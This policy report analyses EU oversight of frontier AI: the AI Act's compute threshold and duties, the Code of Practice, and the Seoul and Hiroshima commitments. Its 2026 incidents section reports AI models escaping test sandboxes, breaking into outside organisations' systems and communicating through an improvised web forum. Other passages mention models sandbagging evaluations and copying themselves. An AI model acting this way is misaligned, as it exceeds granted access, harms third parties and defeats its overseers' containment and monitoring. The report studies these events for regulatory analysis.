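After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to a new focus on long-term priorities and announced that Britain would coordinate the network.

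Britain and the US had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the American body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the center, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that American participation should promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and that the center will continue to advocate for US interests. Britain's announcement did not mention US policy, but the network's new name fits that policy closely, and keeping the US in the network was probably one reason for the change.

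The network's work has also narrowed. The Seoul annex had suggested monitoring incidents and sharing information about models' risks. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists points of agreement about how to conduct and report a test. The members agreed that evaluators should state their aims, explain their methods, report uncertainty and consider different languages. They had not settled how much to disclose when details might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. The list does not include the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

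This narrower work is still useful to the EU. The AI Office cannot enforce rules on dangerous capabilities unless it can measure them, and the pilot exercise showed how easily measurements go wrong. But the network does not decide which results are unacceptable or what a government should do about them, so the EU has to make those decisions under its own law.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and bringing out a model's full abilities. The guidance builds on earlier guidance from NIST, so the US still has considerable influence over the network's methods, although it did not take part in the third joint test. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes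 published their own papers on open questions, but the announcement lists none from the AI Office.

By late 2026 the network still had its ten original members and planned more guidance, particularly on agents. Adan and colleagues searched up to October 2026 and found no joint exercise published after July 2025. The Paris Call of autumn 2026 still mentions the network, however.

### China's position

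China has remained outside the network since its launch. The Seoul Declaration called for protecting "democratic values", which made it harder for China to sign than the Bletchley Declaration, and the annex envisaged a network of "key partners" rather than one open to every country. Singapore and Australia ran the Mandarin tests in the network's second exercise.

China has a possible counterpart to the network's institutes, as Thurnherr and colleagues include it among the countries that established new safety institutes around the Paris summit of February 2025. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by the American think tank IAPS, proposed letting other countries join specific projects as observers. This could have allowed limited technical work with China without giving it a vote. The United States' stated aim of countering authoritarian influence now makes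 even that unlikely.

No Chinese institute appears in the published accounts of the three exercises and the 2026 meetings, so any contact has taken place outside the network's public work. The EU's AI Office therefore has no Chinese partner in the network with which to compare test methods or results for Chinese models offered in Europe.

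## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act, which EU negotiators agreed on in December 2023, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates uses of AI. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) describes the Act's four tiers of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act bans uses in the top tier, such as manipulating people in harmful ways. High-risk systems, which include some used in medical diagnosis and critical infrastructure, must meet rules on data, documentation and monitoring. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and minimal-risk systems face few duties.

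These tiers suit a product with a known purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, since one company can use it to build a translation tool and another to build a system that screens job applicants. Chapter V of the Act therefore regulates the models themselves. It sets rules for all general-purpose models and adds stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk, roughly those that the summits call frontier AI.

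### Which models count, and what every provider owes

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, an exception that became important in 2026.

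The definition contains no number, but in practice, according to a compliance briefing by Tech Jacks Solutions, a model that can generate language counts once its training has used more than 10²³ computing operations, and most commercial language models exceed that amount. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that smaller and cheaper variants also count if the larger model they came from met the test.

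IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the rules apply only to models on the EU market. Foreign companies that offer models there must comply, while a model that its developer keeps entirely in-house appears to fall outside the rules.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out every provider's duties. Providers must document their models and give certain information to authorities and to "downstream" companies that build products on those models. Without that information, a company that puts a model into a medical product, for example, could hardly meet its own duties under the Act. Providers must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

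Providers have been slow to publish these summaries. In August 2026, a year after the duty began, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many companies had given only cursory information about their training data, or none. The Commission had just asked more than 30 of them to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

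The stricter rules concern large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Bletchley signatories worried about several of the same dangers.

Under Article 51, a model enters this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the category is meant for the most advanced models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. The Bletchley Declaration used a similar moving standard but gave no way to apply it, whereas the Act requires a provider to assume that its model has high impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

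A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Developers commonly estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

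A model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) trained on 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) needs an estimated 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations, which is 60% of the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations, which is well above the threshold. The smaller model would exceed the threshold at the same size if its developer trained it on about 17 trillion tokens.

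A company can do this calculation before it starts training. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, state that training takes considerable planning, so providers should know in advance whether they will exceed the threshold. A test based on dangerous capabilities would address the EU's concerns more directly, but nobody could apply it until the model existed.

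### What the threshold misses

Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Many recent models activate a small part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time and is trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the total for the 400-billion-parameter model above, but it is not necessarily less capable. Pinsent Masons asked what DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for training strong models cheaply, means for the threshold.

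The threshold also counts only training compute, so it doesn't reflect the better results developers can get from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools. The Bletchley definition of frontier AI included narrow systems whose abilities could cause harm, but Chapter V applies only to general-purpose models. A model that only designs proteins would therefore probably not be covered, however dangerous it was.

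The threshold can also cover too many models, because as methods improve, models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may be far from the frontier. Technology's Legal Edge notes that a provider can contest the classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk.

The Act provides two ways to cover models below the training-compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model regardless of its training compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of outside experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria the Commission must consider, which include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The European Commission's *Article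 51* still shows the original threshold in the text as of 27 July 2026.

Designation is probably more useful for a small model with unusual abilities. But the Commission first has to notice the model and gather evidence about it, whereas under the compute threshold the company has to do that work.

### Four added duties

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

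Cybersecurity is on the list because anyone who steals a copy of a model can remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot see what it does. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent humans or AI from stealing a model.

A provider must report relevant information about incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Without that assurance, lawyers might advise companies not to report incidents.

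At Bletchley, Rishi Sunak objected to companies marking their own homework. Under the AI Act, providers still evaluate their own models first and decide which safeguards are adequate. They can use the Code of Practice, a 2025 document written for this purpose, to show that they comply. Unlike under the voluntary arrangements of 2023, a public authority can now demand to see these evaluations and safeguards and reject them.

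### What applies when

The rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but no one could enforce them until August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to fine providers for breaking them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office's powers over those providers; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
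| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems (postponed) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products (postponed) |

The postponements come from an amending law, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU adopted the law on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the AI Office's new powers began. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* stresses that the law did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. So the EU gave more time to companies that use AI in hiring or medicine, but kept to its timetable for the models that the summit declarations are mostly about.

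### From a letter to a recall

The AI Office can start by informally asking a company for documents. If it is not satisfied with the answers, it can send a formal request for information, which the company is legally required to answer. Euractiv reported that if the company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, after which the company risks a fine for failing to reply.

The Commission itself can also evaluate a model and require access to it. Before August 2026, such access was voluntary. For example, Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. After an evaluation, the Commission can ask the company to take specific measures to reduce a risk.

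Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of annual turnover. The Commission can also keep a model off the market. On 11 September 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes recall as the strongest measure in the Act and notes that the Commission had not previously raised it in public over specific incidents.

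Losing access to the EU's 27 countries could cost a large developer more than the maximum fine. It would also hurt European businesses that had built products on the model, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate.

Regnier also said that the Act was "fully enforced", but the high-risk rules would not apply for more than a year, and the Commission had only just begun to send formal questions to model developers.

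The AI Office can learn about breaches from sources other than the providers themselves. People who work with AI companies can confidentially report suspected violations to it, and businesses that build on general-purpose models have a separate channel for reporting a provider they suspect of breaking the rules.

### The incidents of 2026

During an internal test of their cybersecurity skills in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and informed the AI Office. Anthropic said that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

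These were small-scale cases of the loss of control that the Bletchley signatories had warned about. They happened just as the AI Office was gaining its powers, and they exposed uncertainty about which incidents the Act requires companies to report and whether it covers models still in testing.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not two other cases involving its agents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent security researchers revealed the case and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal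 incident report. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the reporting duty narrowly. The text leaves room for that. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident or malfunction is "serious" if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
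- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised this. An agent that breaks into a company's servers and copies data may or may not cause serious harm to property. One that looks for a weakness and fails causes none of the listed harms, though a regulator would want to know about it. Bastians and Scientific Panel member Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

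The Act's wording concentrates on harm that has already occurred. This is a flaw, because near misses often show how a worse accident could happen. At Bletchley, Ursula von der Leyen used aviation as her model for incident reporting, and aviation safety bodies study near misses as well as crashes. Still, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI.

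### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

The companies' best defence is that the Act exempts research. IAPP cites Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8), which puts them outside the scope of the Act. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers thought this exemption put testing beyond the AI Office's reach. On that reading, a company has no duty under the Act to contain an unreleased model or report its escape.

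People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission could then argue that a company with powerful models on the European market must assess and reduce their risks, and that this duty covers how it develops and tests them. It would not have to argue that the experiment itself was illegal.

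Some of the Act's wording supports the Commission's position. The Act says providers should know before training is complete whether a model will cross the compute threshold, which would be odd if none of their duties began before release. The purpose of the rules also supports it, since they cover loss of control and a model can escape before anyone sells it. But the exemption is explicit, and a company facing a large fine would have good reason to ask a court to enforce it as written.

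The exemption would be harder to invoke if a company was testing a version of a model already on sale in Europe than if the model was entirely new. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU.

The AI Act binds companies, but the dispute leaves it uncertain whether the Act applies before a model's release. The Bletchley statement on safety testing, which the EU signed, covers that period but is not binding, so neither clearly gives the EU a right to intervene before a dangerous model is released.

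### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission used its new powers for the first time in the last week of August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had sent requests to developers of the "most advanced" models, but had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. She did not name the recipients. The questions covered security, how much access outside evaluators get, how companies respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

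On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. Virkkunen addressed a special meeting of the Scientific Panel the same day. According to Constantin, she said one question was whether companies run their models in environments they cannot break out of. The European Commission recorded that the panel also discussed the prospect of AI that improves itself and whether people can still monitor what models do.

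Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and turned to formal requests, according to Euronews.

The Commission sent more questions in November, asking how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents, Uuk reported. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. That question concerned what the companies' next models might do, so the AI Office was using the incidents to learn about a wider problem.

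Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed to January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. If the investigations open, they may still end without fines, and a company could offer to change its practices long before a court decides how far the research exemption goes.

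### About 40 people

Each of these steps takes staff with technical skills, and the AI Office has few. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in June 2026 that the office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. In September, the New York Times reported that the unit had about 40. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. These unit counts are similar, and the differences may reflect different dates or ways of counting.

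After revelations about Mythos's abilities, Piotr Müller, a member of parliament from Poland, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. By early October, according to Uuk, the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

The Commission has responded partly by citing the expertise available to it. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that ENISA provided support. The Commission can also draw on the Scientific Panel. In August it announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The office had been recruiting for the post in March 2025.

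The Commission also argues that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). Virkkunen promised that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. But this does not address the critics' concern about how well the Commission can use its powers. It needs evidence to impose a fine, and companies with far larger technical teams than its own will contest that evidence.

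A small staff at the office can read 40 risk assessments but can't repeat the tests behind them. In a November open letter to EU leaders, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain described the most demanding duties as resting on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk, the signatories, who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report about their computing use and test results. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. If the Commission opens both investigations, the same small unit will probably have to examine two of the world's leading AI developers while supervising all the others.

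## The Code of Practice and the voluntary commitments behind it

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that may soon face formal investigations, have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code turns the brief duties in the AI Act into detailed steps for companies, such as reporting a cyberattack that involves their model within a set number of days. Governments and companies had already agreed to looser versions of many of these steps in two voluntary texts, a code of conduct that the G7 published in October 2023 and commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024.

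### The Hiroshima code of conduct

In May 2023 the AI Act was still a draft. Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission, expected it to take effect in two and a half to three years at best and wanted a voluntary code in the meantime. After a meeting with American officials on 31 May, she promised a draft within weeks and suggested it might cover watermarking and external audits, according to The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023). Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* adds that the EU and the US planned to present the code to G7 leaders as a joint proposal.

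The G7 had started its own talks on advanced AI, the Hiroshima process, on 19 May. The EU takes part in the G7 alongside the seven member countries. The European Commission says in *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) that it worked on both the G7's guiding principles and the code of conduct that followed from them. It also ran a public survey until 20 October to inform the EU's position, according to *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*. The EU therefore helped write the Hiroshima code, although these accounts do not identify which passages.

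The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions for developers, including testing their systems, publishing reports on what the systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting their models from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The G7 offered the code as guidance "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and left each government free to apply it in its own way.

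The G7 also promised to work with the OECD on ways to monitor companies, and the OECD opened a reporting scheme in February 2025. Companies that take part answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. This makes their practices easier to compare, but the companies report on themselves and face no penalty for a poor answer or for not taking part.

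### What companies promised in Seoul

The companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further than the Hiroshima code on when to withhold a model. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists its 16 original signatories, including the leading American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China.

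Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable without safeguards, and explain how it chose them. It would also check how close its models came to those thresholds and describe how it would keep the risks below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

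A threshold might be the point at which a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. A company whose model reached that point would have to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and judge whether the remaining risk was low enough. If the risk was still too high, the company would have to keep the model off the market.

The company made all of these judgements itself. It was supposed to take advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including, where appropriate, its "home government", meaning the government of the country where it is headquartered. For most of the leading developers that is the US, so the commitments gave the EU little say. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley and later helped to write the EU's Code, welcomed the commitments but said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that they would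 "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test models before release, but three had not yet done so, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

The American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI also joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20.

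METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, collects and compares the published frameworks. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 companies with a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. So 60% of the signatories had kept their promise to publish one, and METR's December 2025 update listed the same 12 companies.

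METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published no frontier AI safety policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance. Samsung is also not among the 12 companies that had published a policy.

These figures count companies that have published a framework, however weak, and leave out those that manage risk well without publishing one. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because the company defines the danger and runs the tests. When a model is released, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was below the threshold or the company had set the threshold too high.

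### How experts wrote the Code

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, taking comments from more than 1,000 participants, including model developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The experts produced three drafts and missed a May 2025 target, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties in the AI Act began to apply. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, later confirmed that the Code was adequate.

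The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters, two of which are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter helps companies write the copyright policy that the Act requires. The Safety and Security chapter, which is only for providers of models with systemic risk, is the one that overlaps with the international texts.

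Nine of the experts, including Bengio, wrote the safety chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it with a statement of their assumptions. They expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to focus on the frontier. They also wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, which had about 40 in 2026.

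### What a company gains by signing

The Code creates no legal duties beyond those in the Act. It is useful to companies because it gives them an accepted way to show compliance. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* promises that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

That certainty is limited, because the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory followed every step and still broke the law, although this seems unlikely unless the company applied the steps badly.

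The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies the AI Office's first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The office began these dialogues in August 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's first months of enforcement will determine whether companies treat the Code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. The formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the office is willing to go beyond dialogue, at least after a public incident.

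Providers have extra time, until August 2027, to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### What the EU borrowed

The AI Act borrows most clearly from the G7's Hiroshima code. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the Act, repeats the G7's list of risks almost word for word. Both mention models that copy themselves and warn of a chain reaction harming "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The G7 published its list in October 2023, before negotiators settled the Act's rules on general-purpose models. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says that the Hiroshima code inspired the Act.

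The list then shaped the Code. Article 56(1) of the Act requires codes of practice to take account of international approaches, and the experts wrote in the first draft that they had done so. The final safety chapter cites the same article and Recital 110 as grounds for the four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Bias and privacy, which the G7 had also listed, became examples that companies should consider when they look for further risks.

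The Commission had helped write the Hiroshima code, so the EU was partly reusing its own work when it incorporated language it had negotiated with its allies into EU law.

The influence of the Seoul commitments is harder to prove. Negotiators had agreed the main rules of the Act five months earlier, so the commitments cannot have shaped those, but they could have shaped the Code, which also requires companies to write a framework, define levels of risk and hold back models that are too dangerous. The Code's final safety chapter does not mention the commitments. Some companies had been publishing such frameworks since September 2023, so the drafters of both may have drawn on the same corporate practice. The commitments probably influenced the Code, given the instruction to consider international approaches and Bengio's familiarity with both, but this is an inference from similarity.

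### The texts side by side

| | Hiroshima code, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | What the AI Office can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk thresholds** | None | Each company sets its own | Each company sets measurable tiers and adds a safety margin | The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk |
| **Evaluation before release** | At several stages, especially before release | Before release; earlier "as appropriate" | Full assessment before release, lighter tests throughout | The duty to evaluate models |
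| **Outside assessment** | Encouraged | Named as best practice; companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Required, with two exceptions | Access for its own evaluations |
| **Incident reporting** | Sharing among companies and with authorities | No specific promise | Reports within 2 to 15 days | The duty to report "without undue delay" |

The last column shows duties and powers under the AI Act, which apply whether or not a company has signed the Code.

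### Risk thresholds

Under the Code, a company divides each of the four main risks into measurable tiers, defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the one its model has reached. The company sets out which safeguards each tier requires and estimates when it will build a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. It also leaves a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

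The Code's safety margin, forecasts and explicit mention of recall go beyond the Seoul commitments. However, the Code does not set a common level of acceptable risk. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to prepare proposals for thresholds before the Paris summit, but each company still chooses its own. Two companies could accept different chances of helping someone build a weapon and both follow the Code, if they justified their choices.

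The AI Office can challenge such a justification and require more safeguards. But the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so the Office would have to argue from the evidence in each case that a company had accepted too much.

### Evaluation before release

The Code is far more specific than the earlier texts about what counts as a proper test. Evaluators must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would. They must also reduce the chance that a model deceives them, for instance by deliberately performing badly. The drafters suggest allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The company then sends the AI Office a report with its results, its reasons for releasing the model and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. It must usually update the report on its most capable models every six months.

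The Code requires a company to send the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on the market, but does not require the office to approve the model. The office may let the company send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. Europeans may therefore be using a model before the office has studied the test results.

The safety chapter also bears on the dispute over whether the Act covers models still in testing. The chapter says companies should manage risks during development, before a model reaches the market. Signatories also commit to using sandboxes, or isolated environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's control. A voluntary code cannot extend the Act, so these commitments do not settle the legal question, but they make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to argue that they had not agreed to contain models during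 testing.

### Outside assessment

In Seoul, companies affirmed a commitment to current best practice, including adversarial testing by outsiders, and agreed that their risk assessments should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to explain how outsiders took part, if they did. The Code specifically requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a new model, unless the model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed or they have searched early and found nobody qualified. A signatory that finds nobody qualified must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

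After release, the company must give outside researchers free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning where available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. The company must not sue them for publishing what they find if they follow certain rules. Without this protection, a researcher who found a serious flaw might keep quiet for fear of being sued. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days.

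These provisions are the Code's largest addition to the earlier texts and the hardest to enforce. Article 55 of the Act requires testing but does not require outsiders to do it, so a company could refuse outside evaluators and argue that its own tests were good enough. The AI Office's main response would be to demand access and test the model itself, but it has few staff to do this.

### Incident reporting

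The Seoul commitments contain no promise to report incidents to a public authority. The Hiroshima code encourages companies to "work towards" sharing and reporting them. The EU's Code sets deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model
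- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The Code's important addition is cybersecurity breaches, which have no category of their own in the Act's definition of a serious incident. That is one reason lawyers disagree about which of the 2026 incidents companies had to report. The Code calls for companies to report a serious break-in like the one at Hugging Face within five days, even if they think it did no serious harm to property.

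A failed attack counts only as a "near miss", which the Code does not require the company to report separately, although a near miss can oblige the company to reassess its framework and update its report on the model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the AI Act with a Californian law that found a related gap: neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are too small to report individually.

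The deadlines are a commitment by signatories rather than a legal requirement, so a company that takes three weeks to report a break-in has not automatically broken the law. The AI Office could still use the missed deadline as evidence of undue delay, though nobody has yet tested that argument in court.

### More for the regulator, less for the public

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish their safety frameworks. Signatories of the Code give the AI Office an unredacted framework within five working days of completing it, but they have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public may therefore learn less than under the Seoul commitments, although the AI Office learns more.

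The Code also changes which government receives information from developers. In Seoul, companies agreed to share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Under the Code, an American developer reports to the EU because it sells there, though it may remove details that national security law requires it to withhold. This may matter more to the EU than any single safety measure, because few companies there build frontier models.

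The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments both cover ways to identify AI-generated content, but the safety chapter does not. The EU deals with that subject in a separate code, and the European Commission said in August 2026 that more than 180 organisations had signed it.

### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice. The Commission's running list is shorter, with 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, and the Commission does not explain the difference there. The 21 include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha.

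xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright rules an overreach and said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation. The Commission replied on its list of signatories that xAI would have to show compliance on transparency and copyright by "alternative adequate means".

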